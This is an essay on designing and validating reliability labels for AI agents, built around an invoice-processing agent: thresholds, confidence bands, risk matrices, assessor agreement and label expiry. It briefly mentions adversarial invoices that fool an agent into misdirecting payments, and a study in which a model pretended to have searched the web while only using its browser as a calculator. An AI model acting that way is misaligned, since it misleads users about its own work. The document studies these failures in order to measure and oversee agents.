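**Varied tasks.** A valve does much the same thing each time, but an agent may receive a new kind of invoice every week. Suppose it handles 2,995 test invoices perfectly, but only 30 of them are scans. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but its failure rate on scans could still be almost 10%.

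Medicine is a better model than aviation here because patients vary too, and drug companies have to count side effects in real people. The Commission wants those counts to come from patients who took the recommended dose for the recommended time, and a separate account of side effects in children. An agent's report could likewise give separate results for scans.

**Correlated failures.** The company might ask a second agent to check the first. If the first gets 1% of invoices wrong and the second independently misses 1% of those mistakes, one invoice in 10,000 will still be wrong after the check. But if both agents use the same model, the second may misread the same invoices. If it misses half of the first agent's mistakes, one invoice in 200 will still be wrong.

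Correlation also makes the test sizes too small. With ten invoices from each supplier and a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the tester needs roughly 8,400 invoices instead of 2,995.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pumps in different factories usually wear out on different days, but copies of a model share flaws. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, an agent that averaged one mistake in 1,000 could misread hundreds in a morning at every company that uses it. Engineers call a failure with a built-in cause like this systematic. IEC says SILs were created because such failures are important, but a SIL's failure rate doesn't show how many customers will have the same problem at once.

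An invoice layout that makes the agent pay the wrong account might appear once in a million invoices in random testing, but a criminal who discovers it can use it every day. IEC requires companies to consider attacks when they analyse hazards and risks, but otherwise leaves security to other standards. A tester should therefore report how often the agent fails on ordinary invoices separately from how it performs when someone is trying to fool it.

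## Choosing categories that match deployers' decisions

The European scale for side effects covers failure rates from more than one in ten to less than one in 10,000, yet the invoice company's break-even rate falls inside one of its bands rather than at a boundary. Adding categories won't necessarily fix this, because a company needs a boundary near the point where its own decision changes. A label is useful if it helps a deployer decide whether to let an agent work alone, use it under supervision or reject it.

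*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a verbal label that made a decision worse. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds and authorized the invasion. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts' knowledge can have negative value if it gives people unwarranted confidence.

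### When an agent can work alone

Suppose a wholesaler pays a clerk $5 to enter an invoice by hand. If an agent enters it instead, the clerk can check the result for $2 and re-enter the invoice for another $5 if it is wrong. A mistake that nobody catches costs $87.

If the wholesaler lets the agent work alone, it saves the $2 check every time the agent succeeds. When the agent fails, the wholesaler pays $87 instead of $7, so it loses $80. If v is the gain per success, L the loss per failure and p the success rate, the average gain per invoice is:

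pv − (1 − p)L

This is positive when:

p > L / (L + v)

The wholesaler's decision threshold is therefore 80/82, or 97.6%. (The invoice company's 98% comes from the same formula. It gains $2 per success and loses $98 per failure, which is the $100 mistake minus the $2 check.)

An agent with a 96% success rate would lose the wholesaler $1.28 per invoice if it worked alone, while one with a 98.5% success rate would gain it $0.77. With 2,000 invoices a month, that is a loss of $2,560 or a gain of $1,540. But the testing firm calls both agents "highly reliable (95–99%)".

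The same label is good enough for a bookshop that loses $20 per failure. Its threshold is 90.9%, so any agent in the band can work alone. A medical supplier that loses $1,000 per failure has a threshold of 99.8%, so it should check the work of every agent in the band. The label is inadequate only for deployers whose thresholds are between 95% and 99%.

Supervised use costs the wholesaler 2 + 5(1 − p) dollars per invoice, compared with $5 for entering invoices by hand, so it also has a threshold: it saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time, assuming the clerk catches every mistake. Few companies would consider an agent that gets most invoices wrong, so testers need fine categories mainly to help deployers decide whether to supervise the agent.

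A boundary doesn't have to match the threshold exactly. Suppose the success rates of agents labelled "highly reliable" are spread evenly from 95% to 99%. Letting the average agent work alone would lose the wholesaler money, so a wholesaler who knows only the label will check them all. If it knew each agent's exact rate, it could stop checking the best ones and gain an average of 21 cents per invoice across all the agents. Splitting the band at 97% would capture 18 of those 21 cents, even though 97% is more than half a point from the wholesaler's threshold. Wrong decisions about agents close to the threshold lose little money, because checking them costs nearly the same as letting them work alone.

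Most companies also know their thresholds only roughly. If the wholesaler has misjudged its loss per failure by a factor of two, its true threshold could be as low as 95.2% or as high as 98.8%. A company this unsure of its costs would gain little from knowing whether an agent succeeds 97.4% or 97.8% of the time.

### Where to put the boundaries

Thresholds are easier to compare as odds. The wholesaler loses 40 times as much from a failure as it gains from a success, so it needs an agent that succeeds more than 40 times for every failure. A company with a loss-to-gain ratio of 100 needs more than 100 successes per failure, which is a success rate above 99.0%, and a company with a ratio of 1,000 needs a rate above 99.9%.

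Categories spaced equally in percentage points therefore suit deployers badly. Forecasting researchers have a similar problem, and *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a method that converts probabilities to odds before rounding.

A tester could set the bands so that the failure rate roughly triples from each band to the next. The table shows which deployers could make a decision from the band alone.

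| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Let the agent work alone if L/v is below | Keep checking if L/v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 332 | 999 |
| 3–10 | 99 | 332 |
| 10–30 | 32 | 99 |
| 30–100 | 9 | 32 |

Each band leaves some deployers undecided, but only those whose ratios fall within a roughly threefold range. By comparison, the firm's 95–99% band leaves everyone with a ratio between 19 and 99 undecided, and the IPCC's "very likely" does the same for everyone with a ratio above nine. The wholesaler, whose ratio is 40, still can't decide if its agent is in the band for 10–30 failures. No public set of bands can suit every deployer, which is a good reason to print the measured rate as well.

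A company that commissions its own test can avoid the problem by telling the tester its costs. It then needs only three categories, which could be called "use alone", "use with checks" and "don't use".

### How many categories

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information people lose by using coarse categories. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated its Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The table shows how much the average error grew. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

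| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 562% |

A few extreme questions inflate the superforecasters' averages, but their median error still grew by 142% with two categories.

Both schemes have seven categories, but ICD 203 reduced the superforecasters' accuracy far less because its top and bottom bands are narrow. Suppose someone gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens. The midpoint of the top seventh of the scale is about 93%, and rounding to it makes the squared error about 13 times as large. Rounding to 97%, the midpoint of ICD 203's top band, only about doubles the error. Useful agents have success rates near the top of the scale, so a tester should put most of the boundaries there.

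These figures probably understate what real readers lose, because most readers don't know the bands and so can't round to the middle of one.

Finer categories help only if the underlying estimates are good enough. Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts slightly improved accuracy on the median question, presumably because some of those forecasts were overconfident. Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of categories that forecasts could be grouped into without a detectable loss of accuracy. This number averaged about six per question and was 11 for a typical superforecaster.

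The size of the test limits how finely an AI agent's reliability can be graded. Only about two non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals fit between 90% and 100% when the test has 200 invoices, compared with about 11 when it has 5,000. If a firm tests 200 invoices and offers six grades above 90%, the grade an agent gets will depend mostly on luck.

Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven verbal categories, and cite research in which people asked for probability words came up with only five or six. They also cite evidence that forecasters can distinguish nine to 12 numerical categories. A scheme that needs more than about six levels should therefore probably use numbers.

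### Words fitted to ordinary usage

Some researchers choose boundaries by asking readers what the words mean. Ho and colleagues put each boundary at the point where people start to think the next word fits better. They fitted bands to seven terms using answers from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, then tested the bands on 27 British analysts. About 79% of the British readings fell inside the fitted bands, compared with 53% for the US list and 56% for the list used by Britain's Defence Intelligence.

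The comparison is somewhat unfair to the US list at the top of the scale. Its band for "almost certainly", 95–99%, contained only 12% of the British readings, while the fitted band of 90–100% contained 96%. According to Ho and colleagues, the Canadian analysts could rate only multiples of 10%, and the British analysts did a similar task, so hardly any answer could have fallen between 95% and 99%, whatever the analysts thought the phrase meant.

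The fitted bands also depend on which other words are in the list. "Very likely" covered 80–90% in the full list, but 80–100% after the researchers removed "almost certainly" and "remote chance". In a list of four terms based on the American public's answers, it covered 75–100%. Ho and colleagues conclude that no vocabulary is universal and recommend developing one for each field.

In a second part of their study, Wintle and colleagues showed 809 people ICD 203's seven terms without any surrounding sentence and asked what each meant. The answers matched the official bands fairly well in the middle of the scale, but people took "almost certainly" to mean less than 95–99%. The researchers therefore suggest reserving some words for extreme ranges such as 0–1%.

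That will be hard to do with everyday words. For *CAPphrase*, Kucharski used an online quiz to collect readings of 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people. In *Tidy Tuesday*'s (2026) analysis of the data, the middle 80% of answers ran from 90% to 99% for "almost certain", and from about 91% to 100% even for "will happen". A band of 90–99% would match how people use "almost certain", but it includes the thresholds of the wholesaler, the bookshop and the invoice company.

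Fitting bands to ordinary usage improves agreement, but it doesn't put the boundaries where deployers' decisions change. People learned "almost certain" from conversations about weather and trains, where the difference between 96% and 98.5% didn't matter.

A tester who has to choose should base the boundaries on deployers' costs and print the numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that printed ranges improved agreement whether or not a word accompanied them. As a compromise, Budescu suggests that each word keep a default range but that authors may print a narrower one when they have good data. For example, if "likely" normally means 60–85%, an author could write "likely (65–75%)". A tester could likewise print "highly reliable (98.1–98.8%)" for the agent described earlier, which passed 4,925 of 5,000 tests.

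### Comparing agents with each other

A relative label, such as AILuminate's grades for chatbots, can't show whether an agent meets a threshold. If the best invoice agent on the market gets 96% of invoices right, "best in class" is true, but the wholesaler would lose money by letting it work alone.

Relative ratings seem more useful once several agents have passed the threshold, but the buyer still needs to know the size of the difference. If the agent works alone, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 82 cents per invoice to the wholesaler. If the top-ranked agent succeeds 99% of the time and charges $1 more per invoice than a rival that succeeds 98% of the time, the rival is the better buy. If the rival succeeded 97.7% of the time, the top-ranked agent would be worth the extra dollar, even though the ranking would be the same.

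Absolute labels have the opposite weakness. As agents improve, more of them reach the top category, until that category no longer helps buyers choose between agents. The tester can then add a category above it. Raising the standard for an existing word would be worse, because the same word would mean different success rates in old and new reports.

### One grade or a profile

A single success rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. Suppose two agents each get 98.5% of invoices right. The first agent's mistakes are all wrong dates, and each loses the wholesaler $20. The second agent enters a wrong date on 1.2% of invoices and pays the wrong supplier on 0.3%, which loses the wholesaler $900 each time. If the agents work alone, the wholesaler gains $1.67 per invoice with the first and loses $0.97 per invoice with the second.

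One extra line in the report, giving the rate of serious failures, is enough to prevent this mistake. A report that listed every measurement could be harder to use, because the manager would have to work out which numbers matter. The tester can leave out any measurement that wouldn't change a decision.

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a single rating to each combination of frequency and severity categories. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. These matrices can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

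For example, suppose a matrix counts a failure as frequent if it affects more than ten invoices in 1,000, and as severe if it costs more than $100 per invoice. A failure is a "low" risk if it is neither, "medium" if it is one of the two, and "high" if it is both. Wrong tax codes affect nine invoices in 1,000 and cost $90 each, so the matrix rates them "low". Duplicate payments affect one in 1,000 and cost $110 each, so it rates them "medium". But the wrong tax codes cost $810 per 1,000 invoices and the duplicate payments only $110, so a company that followed the matrix would fix the less costly problem first.

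Cox showed that such errors can make a matrix worse than random guessing when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common. Failures usually follow this pattern, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst ones.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) checked Cox's argument using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, as the argument requires. The matrix still put the risks in the right order, but its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversed rankings only after adding hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data.

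This suggests that Cox's worst case is less common in practice, though 12 infections with roughly estimated severities are a small test. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further, calling for fully quantitative assessment. The stricter advice is easy to follow when assessing an invoice agent, since a tester can count the failures and the company can estimate what each kind costs.

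### Why coarse grades can attract more sellers

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a tester who wants to inform buyers as well as possible can sometimes do so by publishing less detail. A testing firm often needs the seller's cooperation, and a seller with a mediocre agent may not want the public to see its exact score.

In their model, each seller knows the quality of its product and decides whether to pay for a rating. The tester measures quality perfectly. Buyers know weaker sellers tend not to buy ratings, so they assume an unrated product is poor. In the simplest version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

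Suppose getting rated costs a seller as much as it would gain if buyers raised their estimate of its product's quality by 0.4. With exact grades, only sellers with a quality above 0.8 apply. Buyers think unrated products average 0.4, so a rating would raise their estimate of a 0.7 product by only 0.3, which isn't enough to cover the cost.

Now suppose the tester publishes only whether a product scored above 0.5. Buyers expect an average of 0.75 from products that pass and 0.25 from the rest. Passing therefore raises a seller's reputation by 0.5, and every seller whose product would pass applies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, in which the tester publishes exact scores for the best products and only "pass" for those in the middle.

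| Scheme | Sellers who apply | Buyers' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.21 |
| Pass above 0.5 | 50% | 0.14 |
| Pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | 60% | 0.10 |

The honors scheme works best here because it attracts the most sellers and still gives exact scores for the top products. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that in their basic model, the most informative choice is always either an honors scheme or a pass mark. They add that several letter grades can be better if buyers already know that some sellers tend to be better than others. For example, a well-known company might not seek a "Silver" rating that an unknown rival would pay for.

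This argument depends on how much it costs a seller to be rated. If the cost fell from 0.4 to 0.05, exact scores would keep away only the worst 10% of sellers, and reporting only whether the others passed would lose much more information than it gained. The model also measures a scheme's success by how accurately buyers estimate quality, not by whether they make the right decision. A pass mark of 95% could attract many sellers and still leave the wholesaler unable to decide about its clerk.

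The argument doesn't apply when sellers can't refuse to be rated. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at environmental labels in developed countries and found that only five of 174 voluntary schemes used more than a few levels, while all five mandatory ones did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. A testing firm that can buy access to an agent like any other customer, without the seller's permission, has little reason to hide the score.

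Testers may also publish coarse grades for self-interested reasons. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, attribute the coarseness of credit ratings to rating agencies' pursuit of revenue, though in their model the coarseness can still benefit society. A deployer should therefore ask who paid for a rating.

An honors scheme looks like a sensible compromise for agents when testing is voluntary for sellers. The tester could publish "pass" for agents between 90% and 97%, and the exact rate for agents above 97%. Sellers of mediocre agents would have a reason to take part, and the deployers with the most to lose from a failure would get the numbers they need.

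### Landing just above a boundary

Any boundary gives sellers a reason to aim just above it. Under the testing firm's bands, a seller who improves an agent from 94.6% to 95.1% can change its label from "reliable" to "highly reliable". Improving it further, to 98.9%, leaves the label the same.

The wholesaler, however, gains far more from the second improvement. The first saves it about 2.5 cents per invoice, because the clerk has slightly fewer mistakes to correct. The second saves it about $1.29 per invoice, because the agent can then work alone. If sellers compete only on the label, they will put their effort into the improvement that is worth less to the wholesaler.

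A seller can also cross the boundary by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 94.5% has a 46% chance of scoring at least 95% on 200 invoices. Retaking the test and publishing only the best result would raise that chance.

The tester can make this much harder by basing the rating on the lower end of the confidence interval. An agent would then have to get at least 197 of 200 invoices right to be rated "highly reliable", and the agent with a 94.5% success rate would have a 0.4% chance of doing so.

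Under this rule, good agents often miss the label in small tests. An agent with a true rate of 97% would earn it only about 15% of the time with 200 invoices, but more than 99% with 2,000. That gives sellers of good agents a reason to pay for bigger tests, which deployers should welcome.

Printing the measured rate beside the word also weakens the incentive. Buyers who see 95.1% and 98.9% can tell the two agents apart, so a seller gains something from every improvement.

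### A sample label for the invoice agent

The example label below is based on the earlier test of 200 invoices, but its worst failure is invented. The testing firm chooses the word according to the lower end of the range.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 95.5% correct, reliable |
| Range | Probably 91.7–97.6%, allowing for chance in which invoices the firm tested |
| Meaning of the word | "Reliable" means that the lower end of the range is between 90% and 95% |
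| Unit | One invoice, with the order, supplier, amount and payment date all correct |
| Sample size | 200 invoices |
| Conditions | Version 2.1; 177 of 180 digital invoices correct (98%) and 14 of 20 scans (70%); the agent could draft payments but not send them; nobody corrected its work |
| Worst failure seen | Read $1,200 on a smudged scan as $12,000 and drafted the payment |
| Serious failures not seen | No payments to the wrong supplier, but the test was too small to rule out a rate of 1.5% |
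| Date | November 2026; not valid after a change of model or settings |

A bookshop with the same mix of invoices could let the agent enter them unchecked, because the whole range is above its 90.9% threshold. It would first have to make sure that an error like the $12,000 payment wouldn't cost far more than the $27 it assumed. If half of its invoices were scans, it should expect a success rate of about 84% and keep checking the agent's entries.

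The wholesaler should keep its clerk for now, since the agent's 95.5% accuracy is below its threshold of 97.6%. But if the wholesaler can separate the digital invoices from the scans, it can use the label to investigate a better option. The agent got 177 of the 180 digital invoices right, or 98.3%, which is above the threshold, though its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 95.2% to 99.4%. The clerk could enter the scans and keep checking the digital invoices until the wholesaler has enough results to decide whether the agent can handle those alone.

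## Checking that labels are accurate, consistent and understood

The testing firm based its label for the invoice agent on 200 invoices from November 2026, but deployers will use the label to make decisions about thousands of later invoices. Four checks can show whether they can rely on it for this.

| Check | What the firm collects | What it calculates | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
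| Field accuracy | A random sample of each agent's real work, marked right or wrong | Each agent's success rate and confidence interval | The whole interval is outside the label's band |
| Rater consistency | Labels that several assessors independently choose from the same test records | How often they agree, allowing for chance | Too many agents would get a different label from another assessor |
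| Reader comprehension | Deployers' estimates and supervision choices after seeing the label | Errors in the estimates, and the cost of wrong choices | Too many deployers choose the wrong supervision |
| Continued validity | A record of changes, plus regular random checks | The number of mistakes, compared with a preset limit | A listed change happens, or mistakes reach the limit |

### Comparing labels with later results

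A label is well calibrated if agents with that label later achieve success rates within the band it states. To measure this, the firm has someone check a random sample of each agent's entries against the original invoices. If the interval estimate for an agent's success rate crosses a boundary of the band, the firm needs a bigger sample before it can judge the label.

The firm's scorecard also has to include agents that customers have stopped using. Customers tend to drop bad agents first, so leaving those agents out would make the labels look more accurate than they are.

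No tester appears to have published such a scorecard for AI agents, but there is one for intelligence forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts that Barnes's Canadian unit made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts themselves turned their words into numbers, choosing from nine values between 0 and 10 out of ten, and their managers reviewed the results.

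About 16% of the forecasts got no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate. Two experts from outside the unit then worked out what had happened. They couldn't give a clear answer for about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, usually because the forecast hadn't defined the event precisely enough. When both experts judged the same 50 forecasts, they agreed on 90% of them. After a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

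To measure calibration, Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by their stated probability. If Nₖ forecasts gave the probability fₖ, a share oₖ of those events happened, and N is the total number of forecasts, the calibration index is:

(1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

The analysts scored 0.016, where 0 is a perfect score. The square root of their score is 12.7 percentage points, which is roughly the typical gap between what they predicted and what happened. That gap is about a quarter smaller than the one for the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

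Most of the gap came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were most cautious about the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. A tester who fears blame might likewise give a lower label to an agent that makes payments than to one that sorts email, even if both did equally well in testing.

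Mandel and Barnes shrank the gap to 4.6 points by replacing each value with a more extreme one, such as 7.5 with 9. They chose the replacements using the same forecasts, so the correction would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn that readers who already allow for the analysts' caution would then overcorrect. If agents labelled "reliable (90–95%)" keep achieving 97%, the testing firm should give them a higher label, but it has to tell its customers that it has become less cautious.

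As well as being well calibrated, the labels have to separate better agents from worse ones, which forecasters call discrimination. A firm could achieve good calibration without this by labelling every agent "reliable (50–100%)". The Canadian analysts' forecasts showed very good discrimination. In 94% of pairs made up of one event that happened and one that didn't, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened (counting ties as half). The firm could similarly take pairs of agents with different labels and calculate how often the agent with the higher label does better in the field.

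This scoring is possible only if the words have fixed numerical meanings, as Wintle and colleagues also point out. If 60% of the events that an analyst called "likely" happen, a critic can say the analyst was overconfident, and the analyst can reply that "likely" meant 60%. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study, Mandel and Barnes could translate only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts into numbers. Similarly, if a firm calls an agent "reliable" without giving a numerical band, no one can show that the label is wrong.

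OpenAI has tried a similar check on its own models, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the predictions were about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

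These were rare kinds of misbehaviour in chat, so errors in predicting an agent's ordinary mistakes may be smaller. But even a threefold error would be too large for the invoice company, because its threshold lies between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

### Scoring each agent separately

Suppose 20 agents carry the label "highly reliable (95–99%)". Ten of them get 92% of invoices right and the other ten get 99.9% right. If they all handle the same number of invoices, their combined success rate is 95.95%, so the label passes a pooled check even though none of the agents is in the band.

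The company could lose a lot of money by relying on that check. If it lets one of the 92% agents work alone, it will save $4,000 a month on checking but lose $16,000 to 160 mistakes. If it pays a clerk to check one of the 99.9% agents, it will waste nearly all of that $4,000.

Scoring the agents one at a time shows that all 20 labels fail. With 2,000 invoices each, the intervals are 90.7–93.1% for the worse agents and about 99.6–100% for the better ones.

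The Canadian forecasts show that pooling can hide errors in practice too. The analysts' average forecast was within 0.6 points of the share of events that happened. Their forecasts were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, and these errors almost cancelled out. Mandel and Barnes found the 12.7-point gap only because they also scored each probability value separately.

Even grouping by label is too coarse for agents. With 97% as the middle of the band, the calibration index shows a gap of about one point for the 20 agents as a group, but about four points when calculated agent by agent. Forecasters have to group their forecasts because each event happens only once, whereas a tester can measure each agent's success rate directly.

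### Whether assessors choose the same label

An agent's label may also depend on who assessed it. To check, the firm gives at least three assessors the same records from several dozen agents and forbids them to confer. The records should be raw, because assessors given a success rate would only need to look up the matching label.

Most disagreements will probably be about what counts as a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent scheduled five payments a day early. One assessor accepts them and counts 191 correct invoices out of 200, while a stricter colleague counts 186. The lower end of the confidence interval is 91.7% for the first count and 88.6% for the second. The firm requires at least 90% for "reliable", so the agent gets the label only under the first count.

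The percentage of agents on which assessors agree can be misleading. If two assessors each called 90% of agents "reliable" at random, without reading anything, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The two careless assessors would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1.

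The firm also needs to include agents from every part of the scale. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), experts answered "yes" to 62 of 72 questions about whether a tool had proposed the right values, but an agreement statistic similar to kappa was slightly below zero. When nearly all the answers are the same, such a statistic can't show whether people would agree on harder cases. All five experts considered a hiring tool high-risk under the Act, but they split on a harder case, for which three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell.

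Tests of other AI rating schemes have had mixed results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level on all but one control. They disagreed mostly when documents described a safeguard but there was no proof that it was in force. With a reliability label, a one-level difference could put an agent on the wrong side of a deployer's threshold.

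In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer sorted 20 AI incidents into categories using only the written definitions and agreed with the author on all of them. This shows that clear definitions can help people apply labels consistently, though with only 20 incidents, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 84%.

Training doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade 64 practice intelligence reports against ODNI's standards, mostly on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". Although the graders had detailed descriptions of every level and two hours of training, the reliability of a single grader's scores was only 0.37, meaning that little more than a third of the variation came from real differences between the reports. Averaging three graders' scores raised this to 0.61. Dropping one problematic criterion, about the use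 of visuals, raised it to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders would have.

Averaging graders' scores works when their errors are random, but not when they hold different principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three experts who rated AI answers about mental health agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Some consistently gave high scores to answers that others scored low. An average would give those answers a middling score and hide the disagreement. A testing firm whose graders disagree in this way has to decide what the label means and write that definition down.

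Some schemes have not been tested to see whether two assessors would reach the same rating. The TrustX framework from the Responsible AI Institute rates agents as low, medium or high risk, based on 12 scores from 1 to 3. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) call it "repeatable" in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, but report no such test. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different interpretations can change the result.

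The framework is especially sensitive to disagreement because a single 3 gets an agent rated high-risk. If an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each score, an agent that deserves "medium" has a 46% chance of being rated "high".

Liu and colleagues' example shows how easily this could happen. They rate a typical agent for purchases and payments as medium-risk, giving it a 1 for its authority to act. But their scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that only read or advise, and gives a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions. An assessor who followed the guide would rate many such agents "high". The scores are only illustrative, but the invoice agent could get either rating.

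The assessors should also explain their choices, because the explanations show which definitions need fixing. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched practitioners classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. Several answered a question about a system's intended use incorrectly because they were thinking about how somebody might misuse it. The study didn't measure agreement between assessors, but an agreement score alone would not have revealed that mistake.

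### Testing deployers' estimates and decisions

Deployers can misunderstand a label even when it is accurate and every assessor would choose it. To test for this, researchers could recruit people who buy or supervise agents and randomly show each person one of three labels for the same invoice agent: "highly reliable", "95–99% correct" or "95–99% correct, highly reliable".

Everyone learns the invoice company's monthly volume and its cost per check. Half are told that an uncaught mistake costs $20, and the other half are told $1,000. The thresholds are then 90% and 99.8%, so the whole band lies between them. The right answer for the $20 group is to let the agent work alone, and for the $1,000 group it is to check the agent's work. The company's real threshold of 98% wouldn't work here because it is inside the band.

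Some participants estimate how many mistakes the agent will make in 1,000 invoices, giving a lowest, best and highest estimate. A best estimate between 10 and 50 is inside the band. The other participants decide whether to let the agent work alone, check all its work or reject it, and the firm calculates what each wrong choice would cost.

The firm has to score estimates and decisions separately because people can get one right and the other wrong. A manager who takes the label to mean 92% has misread it but would still make the right choice at either cost. Another might correctly estimate 97% but keep the clerk when mistakes cost $20 because he distrusts software, which would waste $2,800 a month.

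Research on charts has found similar mismatches. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), the designs that produced the least biased estimates did not produce the best decisions. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) compared the two tasks in two experiments with 601 people. The first was inconclusive. In the second, people who made a decision did somewhat better than people who only judged which option was best, the reverse of what earlier work had suggested. The differences were small, but they are a good reason not to assume that a label which improves estimates will also improve decisions.

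Oral and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people because making an estimate first might change the decision. The testing firm should do the same, since a manager who has just written "30 mistakes" may do a calculation they wouldn't think to do at work.

Counting how many people trust the agent can't replace scoring their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that how often people follow an AI's advice doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. If a new label persuaded more deployers to let the agent work alone, their decisions would be better in the $20 case but much worse in the $1,000 case.

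In the closest existing experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer, sometimes with a sign of its confidence, such as a word or a percentage. These signs and others based on sources had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews with eight other users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was correct. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work.

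A manager could make the same mistake by taking "95% correct" to mean that each invoice is mostly right. Testers should therefore also ask participants what the figure is a percentage of.

Numbers may not improve decisions as much as they improve estimates. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people solved puzzles far more accurately with an AI's suggested answer than without it, but adding the AI's predicted probabilities had no clear further benefit. Those people judged one answer at a time, whereas a deployer sets a policy for thousands of invoices, so numbers might help deployers more.

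The firm should decide beforehand what result would make it change the label. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 people in each group. If the range alone does as well as the range with the word, the firm can drop the word.

### When to suspend a label

A label that passes all these tests can become wrong when the agent or its work changes. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent after changes to its capabilities, tools, access to data or deployment setting. The rules for reassessing the invoice agent could be as follows.

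| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, settings or standing instructions | Suspend the label and retest |
| New tool or connection to another system | Suspend it until the agent has passed tests that use the tool |
| Permission to send payments as well as draft them | Suspend it and test for serious failures |
| A different mix of invoices | Recalculate the success rate, and suspend the label if the rate leaves the band |
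| A new kind of invoice | Keep checking that kind until there are enough results |

The fourth rule works only if the report gives separate results for each kind of invoice. The agent correctly processed 98.3% of digital invoices and 70% of scans, so its expected success rate falls below 90% once scans make up more than about 29% of the total. A company can track the share of scans without waiting for mistakes to appear.

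A label also needs an expiry date, because performance can drift without an announced change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted the models' instructions during that time, which may explain some of the drift, but a customer might not have known that.

Suppose the company has let a 99% accurate agent work alone. It could have a clerk check 200 random invoices a month, for $400 instead of $4,000, and suspend the label if six or more are wrong. An agent that is still 99% accurate would trigger this rule by chance about once in five years. If its accuracy fell to 95%, it would have about a 94% chance of triggering the rule in the first month. The company should also suspend the label after a single payment to the wrong supplier, though 200 checks a month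 will usually miss failures that rare.

The sample must be random. If the clerk checks only the invoices that the agent flags as doubtful, the clerk will miss mistakes in the invoices the agent was confident about.

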